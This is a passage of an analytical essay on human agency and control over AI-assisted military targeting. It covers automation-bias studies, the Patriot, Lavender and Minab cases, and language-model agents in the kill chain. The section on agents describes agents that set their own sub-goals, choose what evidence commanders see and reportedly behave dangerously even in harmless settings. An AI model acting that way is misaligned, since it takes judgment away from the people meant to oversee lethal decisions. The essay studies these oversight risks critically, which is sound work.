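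When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3% in the second (423 participants). In those cases, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed their answer in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that gave its verdict in a text box, and in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid.

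These people may have been reasonable to give in. They couldn't look at the symbol again, nobody told them how they were doing, and on average they were only about 55% confident in their first answers. In the first experiment, those who gave in had been less confident (49%) than those who held firm (66%). Someone who is half sure and thinks a colleague is better at the task has good reason to defer. The experiment does show how readily people follow advice when they have nothing to check it against. The officer is in much the same position if her file contains only a still picture and a score.

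Less time makes checking harder. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments. In one, people searched X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. They performed worse with less time, whether or not they had a decision aid, and those with an aid agreed with many of its wrong recommendations. In the other, people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions and caught fewer of the system's mistakes when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. The officer has longer, at ninety seconds, but a target file contains much more than a suitcase.

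Accuracy can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose the officer's software gets eight entries in forty wrong. She is wary of it and catches six, so two mistakes reach the aircrews. After an upgrade, the software gets only two wrong, but by then she has approved hundreds of correct entries in a row and catches neither. The aircrews still receive two bad targets, even though the software makes a quarter as many errors. A real upgrade would probably help more than this, though less than a test of the software alone would suggest.

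The volume of targets each person handles also matters. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using the Maven Smart System needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. This leaves far fewer people who might notice that a supposed warehouse in a picture is actually a bakery.

Advice can affect how people weigh lives as well as what they believe about a target. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. Their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Nearly half of the cadets changed their answer, 20 of the 41 with a robot and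 10 of the 21 with a human.

The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again, which suggests that many of them had no firm view on the question. But the study had no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. The human adviser was also just as persuasive, so the finding applies to advice from people as much as to advice from AI.

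### When rejecting is harder than approving

Like the Austrian counsellors, the officer may find it easier to agree with the software than to reject its output. Suppose that approving an entry takes one keystroke, while rejecting it means giving a reason on a form, which takes forty of her ninety seconds. A board shows how many targets each shift has cleared, and her commander reads it every morning. She still has the formal power to reject any entry, but she will probably use it only when she is certain, which she seldom is after ninety seconds.

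How the software presents its output also matters. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2023) reviews an experiment with a simulated command-and-control task. Mistakes by a highly reliable aid did more damage to people's decisions when the aid recommended what to do than when it only supplied information. People given only information still have to work out the decision themselves, which gives them a chance to notice that something is wrong.

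The aircraft and robot experiments probably understate this effect, because participants gave their own answer before receiving any advice. But the officer sees 0.91 before she has formed a view of the building. If she had first decided it was a bakery, she would have had some reason to defend that judgment.

Defaults matter most when someone can't decide in time. In the Belgian experiment with time limits, a participant who ran out of time moved on to the next trial. A Patriot battery in automatic mode fires unless the crew stops it, so a crew member who hesitates has in effect approved the shot.

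### Losing the skill to work without the software

A person who works with an automated aid for years may lose the skills needed to challenge it. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) lists skill decay among the risks of autonomous systems. It cites a study of airline pilots whose fine control of an aircraft had deteriorated because automation did so much of the flying.

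This kind of loss affects every part of agency. An officer who hasn't read raw video for two years is worse at noticing a bread van, so she understands less. She also reads more slowly, so she has less time to think in a ninety-second review. If the network fails, she may have to choose between using yesterday's list and doing nothing, because she can no longer build a list herself.

People may also learn the machine's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), volunteers did a medical classification task with help from an AI that made a systematic error. They kept making that error after the researchers took the AI away, and extended it to ambiguous images. Their errors did not decline as they went on, so they were probably not just adjusting to working alone. They seem to have picked up the AI's rule without meaning to.

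A second opinion from a colleague may therefore be worth less than it appears. If everyone on the officer's shift trained with the same software, they may all have learned to see trucks at night as a sign of rockets. The evidence comes from pilots and volunteers, though, and little research exists on how soldiers work with AI over time.

### Feeling in charge and being in charge

Psychologists call the feeling of causing something through one's own actions the "sense of agency". They can ask people how responsible they feel, but people may give the answer that makes them look good. Some researchers therefore prefer an indirect measure based on people's estimates of time, which Caspar's team used in its electric-shock experiment. In a 2012 flight-simulator study that used this measure, the sense of agency fell as automation took over more of the flying.

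The Belgian Royal Military Academy has tested whether the same happens in decisions to attack. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, 31 cadets watched a simulated radar display with 100 grey squares, each representing ten allied soldiers. If an enemy appeared and a cadet held fire, five allies died. If the cadet attacked, the enemy died, but any allies who were too close might die too. The cadets had no help in some trials, and in others they received either processed information or a recommendation.

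In the team's later study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets playing drone operators worked alone, with an AI that favoured attacking, or with one that favoured restraint. The advice influenced what they did in morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than when working alone. But the indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in difficult cases than in easy ones, so a hard choice can make people feel more involved even while an AI's help makes them feel less responsible.

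The experiment on time limits involved 36 cadets and officers, who had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide on an attack. Afterwards they rated their responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 with the 15-second limit and 70.8 with the 4-second limit. These drops are small, and they still felt largely responsible under every condition.

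The researchers had expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI and to change their decisions. But the only factor they report as affecting the number of attacks was the type of situation. Participants attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60% of the dilemmas. So the study is evidence that AI and time pressure slightly weaken the feeling of responsibility, but not that they lead to worse decisions.

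Feelings are a poor guide to agency in the AutoPractices sense. In the robot experiments, people became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was random and put them in no better position to decide. People can also have agency without noticing it. The commander who set the ninety-second limit may have thought of it as routine scheduling, but that decision probably affected the bakery more than anything the officer did.

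An air force that asked its officers whether they felt in control could therefore get a reassuring answer from people with very little agency. The feeling still matters because someone who doesn't feel responsible may take less care. But the air force would have to check separately whether its officers can catch mistakes.

### How far this applies to trained soldiers

Most of the people in the robot experiments had no military training, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task looked nothing like real targeting. To find out whether soldiers might do better, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country study.

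The table covers the easier rounds in which an AI gave advice, except for its first row, which covers the practice rounds.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice, as reported | 44.4% | 45.1% |

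Cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow bad advice. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was thoroughly tested as when told it was still in testing, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes AI, may explain the result.

But the comparison between cadets and civilians has problems. The civilians took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar, and the cadets took it three years later. The civilians' practice scores were also little better than chance, so they had less reason to trust their own judgment. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they acknowledge that they can't prove training caused it.

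The last row of the table is meant to measure algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice, but the figures probably exaggerate the difference. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but its count of 1,592 civilian rounds is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 1,560). If the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, many of the apparent rejections were people keeping a correct answer.

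Rejecting good advice can be deadly, though. Kahn and colleagues attribute the 1988 shootdown of the Iranian airliner to this mistake. On their account, the combat system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. All 290 people on the airliner died. The crew had the power to overrule the system, and the civilians would have been safer if the crew had deferred to it.

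Other evidence counts against the gloomier view. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* cites laboratory studies in which automated aids helped people notice relevant details, make fewer errors and reach correct decisions faster. The aids that took over most of the task often brought the largest gains. An Australian Army study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, asked participants to decide whether to shoot, with and without AI that interpreted what they saw. In simple situations, where they trusted their own senses, the AI made no significant difference.

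This fits with the robot experiments, where participants who had only glimpsed a symbol deferred most of the time. People who can see the target for themselves have little need to defer. The officer can see the warehouse only through the file, so she is closer to those participants than to an infantry soldier looking down a street.

The West Point result may also make us too optimistic about the officer. The cadets received bad advice about half the time, often enough to make them suspicious, while the officer's software may be right for weeks on end. The cadets were about 22, took the test for a little course credit, and knew nobody would die if they were wrong. On the other hand, a real officer has more experience and can usually consult colleagues and a legal adviser. Soldiers may also experience orders differently from civilian volunteers, which *The effect of military training on the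 sense of agency* (2020) set out to test. Experiments with cadets are a better guide to soldiers than experiments with students, but nobody has yet run one on officers several months into a war.

### The Patriot shootdowns

One way to explain the deaths in a real case is to ask what would have prevented them. If the decision-maker needed more time, a better understanding of the system or more power to stop it, lost agency is part of the explanation. If she needed correct information that nobody in her position could have found, the problem was bad data. If she would have made the same decision anyway because her orders called for it, the problem was bad policy. A case can easily involve all three problems.

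During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March, one hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and grew worse because the units normally favoured the automatic settings.

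The British defence ministry's investigation into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot's computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover many different missiles from around the world. The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed, so it didn't answer the battery's electronic challenge. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

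Bad data contributed, since a working transponder might have saved the aircraft. But investigators also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew lacked agency because they didn't know how loose the computer's criteria for a missile were, and their training discouraged them from waiting. Bad policy and lost agency are parts of the same explanation, because the army's policy took away the crew's chance to think.

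If the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew, so it would be unfair to say the army should have trained its crews to hesitate. Tighter classification criteria would have helped without adding any delay, and the people who could have set them had far more than a minute to do so.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that some reviewers spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

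The Israeli army denied this account, saying it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

In a footnote that relies on a later *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues also judge the claim that reviewers spent only seconds on each file likely to be wrong. They suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Neither the footnote nor the army's denial is enough to settle the matter. Records of how long reviewers spent on each file would settle it, but the army hasn't published any.

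If the officers were right about the 20 seconds, this was an extreme case of nominal human control. The check could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man with the wrong phone or the same name as a fighter. At an error rate of 10%, 37,000 names would include about 3,700 mistakes.

But more time would not have prevented all the civilian deaths. The officers told Abraham that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a single junior militant. A reviewer who spent a whole day on the file, and correctly concluded that the man was a militant, could still have approved a strike that killed the man's family and neighbours. The policy explains those deaths better than the reviewer's lack of agency does.

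Policy may also explain many of the mistaken identities. According to Abraham's sources, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample and finding them about 90% accurate. Whoever made that decision knew roughly how often the system failed and could have refused to use it. If the account is true, those commanders had more agency than the reviewers, and they used it to accept a high error rate. In Kahn and colleagues' version, which rejects the 20-second figure, the explanation also lies with the commanders.

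### The school at Minab

Much less is public about the American strike on the school in Minab, which killed about 120 children. The preliminary inquiry blamed outdated intelligence. Press reports citing American officials also mention ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

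The reported causes suggest that both bad data and lost agency may have contributed to the strike. The intelligence was reportedly outdated, and a current map might have prevented the strike however little time anyone had. But public satellite pictures showed the correct information, and a person with enough time and a reason to look could have found it.

Ignored warnings, by contrast, would mean that someone had understood the danger and spoken up, but it made no difference, like the officer who rejects the bakery after her list has already gone to the aircrews. The fault could then lie with a commander who dismissed the warning, or with a procedure that never delivered it to anyone who could cancel the strike.

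Over-reliance on AI is the hardest of the reported causes to assess. Palantir's statement doesn't rule it out, because people can trust software too much even when it works as designed. The use of Maven doesn't establish it either, because outdated information can lead people to bomb the wrong building without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners misidentified it, partly because their databases still showed the embassy at its former address.

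Outsiders can't decide between these explanations without information that isn't public. They would need to know how old the image in the target file was, whether the software displayed its date, who reviewed the file and for how long, what the warnings contained, and who received them.

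## Agency shared between people and machines

Asking whether people at Minab relied too much on software assumes that an investigator could separate the people's contribution from the software's. Some researchers doubt this is always possible. They think agency in a modern headquarters is distributed, meaning the capacity to act arises from people and machines interacting and belongs to neither alone.

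This complicates the view that human agency is a precondition of responsible use. If people in such a headquarters have no agency apart from the machines, an air force can't protect human agency simply by keeping a person at the approval step. Bode, who has applied the idea of shared agency to military AI, still thinks people must exercise agency over the use of force.

### People, objects and actor-network theory

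The idea draws on actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and other sociologists developed in the 1980s. The theory describes people and objects in the same vocabulary, calling both "actants". Bode quotes a definition of the term: "whoever or whatever takes part in the process". The officer with the forty targets is an actant, and so are her software, her screen and the clock that times her ninety seconds.

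In one of his examples, Latour argued that having a gun changes what a person can do and may want to do. Someone who only meant to hurt an enemy may end up killing him if a gun is within reach. Latour therefore rejected both the claim that guns kill people and the claim that people kill people. He would explain the death by looking at the person and the gun together.

The officer and her software combine in a similar way. She would never have picked the warehouse out of thousands of buildings without the software, but the 0.91 it gave the warehouse would have hurt nobody without her approval. Bode adds that the software isn't independent of people either, since people designed it and labelled its training data. Somebody once tagged pictures of trucks outside rocket stores, and that work still affects the officer's list. Harper reports that, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI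 chief, units using Maven also "reconstruct" the process to improve it.

It doesn't follow that the officer has no agency of her own. A short-sighted pilot can't land without glasses, but it is still the pilot who sees the runway. Similarly, the officer's ability to understand, decide and act may depend on software and still be hers. Bode's practical argument needs only the weaker claim that a person's agency depends on the arrangement she works in. That claim is hard to dispute and fits the AutoPractices definition.

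### The trouble with "better at" lists

Armed forces often describe people and machines as a team in which each does what it is best at. Bode quotes a 2018 British defence ministry paper that uses this principle to decide which tasks to automate. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* gives the goal as "human decisions at machine speed", which would combine the advantages of people and machines.

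Engineers call a list that divides work between people and machines a MABA-MABA list, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". The psychologist Paul Fitts helped produce a famous early one for air traffic control in 1951. In it, people had the advantage in improvising and judgment, and machines had the advantage in speed and routine work.

Bode, following the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, objects that these lists treat strengths as fixed, as if a machine could take over one task without changing the person's other abilities. Suppose the air force uses software to search drone video, because machines are faster at it, and leaves the officer to judge the context, because people are better at that. But she learned the context by searching the video, so she loses the practice that made her good at judging it. She also has the new task of watching for the machine's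 rare mistakes, which people do badly.

The lists also go out of date. Bode's own sketch of typical differences includes a machine's inability to say "I don't know", but today's language models can say it, though not always when they should. Still, dividing the work by strengths makes sense for some self-contained tasks, such as having the Phalanx, rather than a sailor, aim at an incoming missile.

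### Two shifts, one system

Bode pictures distributed agency as a line, with human agency at one end and machine agency at the other. Five sample practices, labelled P1 to P5, lie along it. A practice is a way of using a system, so one system can appear at several points.

Suppose the day shift in the operations centre uses the officer's software only to collect and organise pictures. Rockets have been fired from one district, and an analyst asks it for every picture of six buildings there. She goes through them, phones a colleague who knows the town and reports one building as a possible rocket store. The software influenced the result because it determined which pictures she saw. But she chose the question and weighed the evidence, and she could do the same job without the software, though more slowly.

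The night shift uses the same software to recommend targets. The software searches the whole district without a request and produces the officer's list, so it has already determined what to look for, what counts as evidence and what the answer is. This is close to the machine end of the line, even though the officer, unlike the day analyst, has the authority to approve a strike.

The two shifts run identical code, so something else must explain the difference. Bode mentions automation bias, the volume of data, lack of time and the wish to fight at machine speed, which makes any human delay look like a fault. These pressures can change a practice gradually. Suppose the commander sends half the day shift elsewhere. The remaining analysts can't review all the pictures, so they have the software rank the buildings first. A month later they look only at the top ten. The software now nominates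 targets, although nobody decided that it should. Bode also warns that people come to regard what they do every day as appropriate. A new analyst who joins that month will learn that this is how the job is done.

Bode therefore wants armed forces to place their practices on the line, see which way those practices are moving and decide what to accept. Relying heavily on machines may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets, but processing can turn into nominating, as it did on the day shift.

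A single line is also too simple. If the air force gave the officer a whole day for each target but never told her about the trucks, she would have more time but no more understanding, and it isn't obvious where on the line she would belong. The NATO team's six dimensions of control would show this better because they record time and understanding separately.

### Schwarz on moral thinking

If agency depends on the arrangement, the air force might restore it by giving the officer more time, the raw video and a colleague to argue with. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz doubts this would be enough, because working inside such a system changes how people think about right and wrong.

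Schwarz argues that a network of sensors, software and screens shapes what its users want to do and what they consider justified. Schwarz therefore rejects the common view that weapons are neutral tools, though that view works well enough for a rifle. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles calls this kind of network a "cognitive assemblage". One of her everyday examples is the digital assistant, which affects how people remember things and find their way around.

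The software can use only what engineers can turn into data, which is fairly easy for a chair or a truck but hard for friendship or enmity. The officer's file might therefore include trucks but leave out neighbours. She might start to ask whether 0.91 is high enough and stop asking who might be inside. Once the screen labels the building a rocket store, she may interpret unclear details to fit and mistake sacks of flour for rocket fuel. Schwarz cites the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who found this habit in drone warfare. If the software predicts that the rockets will move at dawn, the officer may also feel that waiting is irresponsible.

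An officer is less able to object to software than to a human commander. After a year working for a commander, she knows his prejudices and when to question his orders. She could perhaps learn the software's weaknesses too, but engineers keep updating it, and each update may make what she has learned out of date.

Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Schwarz relies on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility. But Schwarz doubts that people working with AI-enabled weapons can meet its conditions, including that the decision be their own. Human control can't simply be restored if the person meant to exercise it has learned to think in the system's terms. Given ten more minutes, the officer might spend them checking the arithmetic behind the score. Schwarz fears that people will lose their moral skill, as they lose any skill they stop using, but still considers "meaningful human control"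 a useful legal idea because it can secure at least some human involvement.

The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. The studies Schwarz cites mostly show that people trust computers too much, not that they lose moral skills. In the Belgian experiment with time limits, participants almost never attacked when it was clearly unjustified, so working briefly with AI under pressure hadn't made them indifferent. Years of such work might, but the American use of body counts in Vietnam suggests that a bad measure can make people indifferent without AI. If institutions can teach such habits, they can also try to break them. For example, the air force could make the officer write down who she thinks is in the building before it shows her the score.

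The political scientist Jon Lindsay takes nearly the opposite view in an essay in *Myth, Power, and Agency* (2025), by Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues. Lindsay argues that AI makes prediction easier and so increases the demand for what prediction can't supply, including human judgment. Even a fully automated drone needs people to specify its targets and decide to use it. Lindsay thinks human judgment has "arguably not changed much since the Bronze Age", but doesn't find this reassuring. The *Iliad* is largely about what Achilles does in a rage, and Lindsay expects similar passions in the people who use military AI to cause its worst horrors.

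Lindsay and Schwarz could both be right, but about different people. The general who decides what the software should look for may have more to judge than generals used to, while the officer who works through the resulting list has less.

### Whether anyone is left to answer

If agency is spread over a network, everyone in it can blame another part of it. The officer can blame the software, its designers can blame the people who labelled the data, and the commander can blame all of them. Bode accepts that distributed agency makes responsibility gaps more worrying, since international law is built around human responsibility. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* argues that the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility. A theory that credits machines with agency could give commanders that pretext.

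Defenders of the theory can reply that having an influence is different from being responsible. If a speeding driver skids on ice and hits someone, the ice is part of the explanation, and Latour would call it an actant. But nobody blames the ice, and its role in the accident doesn't halve the driver's blame. Even Schwarz, who thinks agency is distributed, holds that the task of exercising moral agency in human-machine systems "must fall fully to the human".

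More than one person can be fully responsible for the same harm. If two people push a parked car off a cliff, each can be responsible for the whole loss. So the software's large contribution to the decision doesn't in itself reduce the officer's responsibility for the bakery. She is less responsible because she didn't know about the trucks and had no time to find out. An investigator should therefore ask what each person knew and could have changed, and needn't work out anyone's share of the agency.

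This reply shows that only people can be responsible for the strike, but not that any particular person is. Schwarz's "must" assigns a duty to people who, according to the same article, often can't carry it out. Bode's contribution to Csernatoni and colleagues suggests a partial remedy, which is to decide beforehand what the person in the loop is for. That person might be there to correct errors, protect the dignity of the people affected or be accountable. If the purpose is accountability, then before the first list arrives, the air force has to give that person the authority, information and time that accountability requires.

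### Agents that choose what to look for

Unlike the officer's software, which does one job, an AI agent can work out for itself which jobs need doing. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* illustrates the difference with holiday planning, where an ordinary chatbot suggests the best time to visit Italy and an agent also books the flights and the hotel.

Many AI agents consist of a language model with memory and tools, such as a database or the controls of a drone's camera. The model reads an instruction, plans steps, uses a tool, checks the result and repeats this process until it assesses that the goal has been met.

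The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that armed forces can't use such agents for some parts of targeting and still keep human judgment there. The main example is data fusion, combining information from many sources into one picture. Suppose a commander thinks that a hostage is in one of several trucks. Older systems could look only for what they were programmed or trained to find. An agent could take the request in plain language, search every feed and report that three cameras had caught a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes.

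Davidovic identifies four features that make agents useful for this work, and thinks the same features displace human judgment. Applied to the bakery, they might look like this:

| Feature | What an agent might do | What people no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send a drone for a second look, then stop searching | When there is enough evidence, and when to ask a person |
| Interpretation | Take an informant's "deliveries after dark" to mean rockets | What unclear evidence means |
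| Pursuit of goals | Turn "stop the rocket fire" into a ranked list of buildings | What the commander's order requires |
| Dynamic memory | Accept weaker evidence because a similar building held rockets last week | Which past cases are relevant |

Armed forces have let computers do their calculations for decades, but an AI agent built on a language model may also choose what to find out and interpret what it finds. Written rules don't fully return those judgments to people. If engineers tell the agent to consult an officer whenever a target's identity is doubtful, the model still has to interpret "doubtful".

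Davidovic proposes, as a minimum test, that human judgment must be part of an ordinary explanation of why a strike hit one target and not another. If AI agents gathered, selected and interpreted the evidence, their work provides most of that explanation. An officer had to approve the strike, but her approval doesn't explain why a bakery was on her target list.

### Three replies to Davidovic

A person still makes the final decision, but Davidovic compares her to a prosecutor who is given incomplete evidence. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone like the suspect was near the murder and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges an innocent person in good faith. People would explain the mistake by pointing to what the officer left out.

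Somebody has always selected what commanders see. When human analysts made the selection, their judgment explained it, and an investigator could ask them about it. This difference from selection by machines supports Davidovic's view.

A second reply is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agents. Davidovic accepts that people needn't decide every step. But an agent that sets its own sub-goals and changes its plan as it learns may do things that neither its developers' intentions nor the commander's can explain.

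People could instead supervise the agents as they work. Davidovic thinks agents process too much information too quickly for anyone to follow without another AI system. The supervisors would then be judging whether the agents were working properly, leaving nobody to judge whether the warehouse held rockets.

These are good answers, but the argument may apply to more than agents. The officer's current software isn't an agent, yet its reliance on night-time trucks still explains the strike on the bakery better than anything she thought. Davidovic contrasts agents with older systems whose rules people set in advance, but nobody in the air force chose the rule about trucks. Either the test also rules out a lot of software that armed forces already use, or agents make an old problem worse without creating a new one.

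"Impossible" is also too strong if the officer can look beyond what the agent selected, as a prosecutor can demand the whole police file. She can't question a score of 0.91, but she could ask an agent what else would explain trucks at night, and it might find the bakery's opening hours. She would then understand the target better than she does now. But the agent would also be selecting what to include in its answer, so she would sometimes need to check it against the video, and ninety seconds is too short to do so. INSS's *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, a commentary from the US National Defense University, adds that tracing an agent's output to its data isn't enough for accountability. A record of which data counted most doesn't show whether the strike should have happened.

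Davidovic's conclusion is most convincing for fast targeting, where a person sees a summary and has no time to question it. It is less convincing for a planner who has three days and access to the sources.

### Agents in military use in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", as Davidovic notes. In June, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which it is developing with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. The network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. The Pentagon says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", but this doesn't address Davidovic's worry about how agents assemble the options. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports continuing concern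 about the power and governance of such agents.

Other projects are less directly involved in the use of weapons. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, a test system in which soldiers direct agents by drawing on a shared map. The start-up Edgerunner AI released WarClaw, an agent tool for the military, in April. According to Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026), former operators trained WarClaw on military tasks, while research has found that agents built from well-known language models can behave dangerously even in harmless settings.

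Armed forces are building and testing agents for the work that worries Davidovic, but there is little public evidence of what the agents have done in combat. Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far such uses have gone and finds no public evidence that Lattice, a widely advertised system for fusing battlefield data, is built around a language-model agent. Maven's large role in the war with Iran doesn't show that agents chose what information people saw. Reports that American forces used language models in the war don't show this either, since a model can be used just to summarise documents on request, which takes little initiative.

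Supporters of AI agents expect people to keep using their own judgment. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report that the Pentagon's AI office helped to fund, Benjamin Jensen calls for smaller staffs whose experts check the agents' recommendations and take over if networks fail. The plan depends on experts keeping skills that they will use less often. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied AI decision support for ammunition supply and for planning daily air missions. It concluded that AI could make both faster, with fewer people, while maintaining human judgment. That is plausible, especially for ammunition, because a clerk can check the AI's figures by counting the shells.

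The sharpest disagreement is about which tasks are safe to hand over. *Agentic Warfare*, by Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon, would let agents advise, recommend or orchestrate depending on the stakes, and would require more human judgment for lethal functions. It lists battle management and the fusion of surveillance data among the functions that can take more machine support sooner. Davidovic argues that these are the functions in which people lose their say over who dies. If the fused data misidentifies a bakery as a rocket store, extra care at the lethal step may come too late.

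Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents would be unrealistic, and that armed forces should instead stop treating final human approval as a safeguard where it can't work. They should also test agents together with the people who use them, limit how far human judgment may be from the outcome, and build in some rules that no language model interprets. For instance, the officer's air force could program a fixed check that sends any building without a recent daytime picture to an analyst, whatever the agent has concluded about the trucks.

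## When agency has to be exercised, from design to attack

An engineer might program a fixed check on old pictures a year before the officer sees her list of targets. If the check prevents an attack on a bakery, the engineer made the decision that mattered, and the officer may never hear about it. Perhaps nobody needs to exercise agency at the moment of an attack, as long as people exercised enough of it beforehand.

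### Limits set before launch

The hardest case is an off-the-loop weapon, because nobody can correct it after launch. The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks people can still use such weapons responsibly. In *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood (2026) borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon follows them. Wood requires a person only in the policy loop.

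This contradicts the original demand for meaningful human control. Richard Moyes of Article 36, who coined the phrase, wanted such control over "individual attacks", and Human Rights Watch has also insisted on it. Wood calls this demand a ban in disguise. It would rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades, and perhaps older weapons that scatter several warheads over an area, since nobody can foresee exactly what each warhead will hit.

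Wood compares an autonomous weapon to a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 72°F controls the office temperature, although the thermostat switches the heating on and off by itself. If the office should be warmer because a visitor is ill, the person setting the thermostat has to account for that, because the thermostat can't. Even if it can be set only in the early morning, someone who forgets the visitor has been careless but hasn't lost control. Wood uses this example against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who require the system itself to respond to moral reasons.

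Suppose a commander expects enemy tanks to use a forest road before dawn. She has a loitering munition whose radar and heat camera can tell a tank from a car, but not reliably from a bulldozer (a weakness Wood also discusses). The enemy is jamming radio signals, so she won't be able to contact the munition after launch. She sets four limits:

- Area: three kilometres of road, leaving out a quarry where bulldozers work
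- Time: 40 minutes from four in the morning, after which the munition disarms itself
- Target: only vehicles that both sensors identify as tanks
- Warhead: big enough to destroy a tank but not a house

Each limit removes some possible mistakes. Suppose a bus uses the road every two hours, but the commander doesn't know the timetable. The chance that one enters the area during the 40 minutes is 40/120, or one in three. A ten-minute limit would reduce it to one in twelve. If she finds the timetable, she can choose a time between buses.

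A commander who confines a munition to an empty stretch of sea has agency over the attack, even if she is asleep when it happens.

### A bus arrives

At ten past four, a nearby village starts to evacuate, and an unscheduled bus turns onto the road. If its sensors work, the munition doesn't attack the bus, so the commander's limit on targets protects people she didn't know were there.

But suppose the bus gets stuck behind a tank. The munition correctly identifies the tank and attacks it, and the explosion kills twenty passengers. No sensor has failed, but the commander had judged that the attack would be proportionate on an empty road. A person watching the road could have waited two minutes for the bus to pass.

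Wood argues that soldiers control what they set in motion, but never the outcome. Someone could step in front of a bullet after a soldier has fired it. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building full of enemy fighters still controls the grenade, even knowing that a civilian might be inside. If a civilian is harmed, a commander who took sensible precautions was unlucky, but one who ignored an obvious risk used her control badly, like someone who fires a gun blindly into the air.

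This is a good answer to who is responsible, because it identifies the commander, but it's less helpful on whether she should have launched the munition. A bullet may be in the air for a second, but the munition can circle for up to 40 minutes, so the facts have far more time to change. Wood accepts that precautions should increase with distance and time. The commander should therefore count her inability to reverse the decision as one of the risks of the attack.

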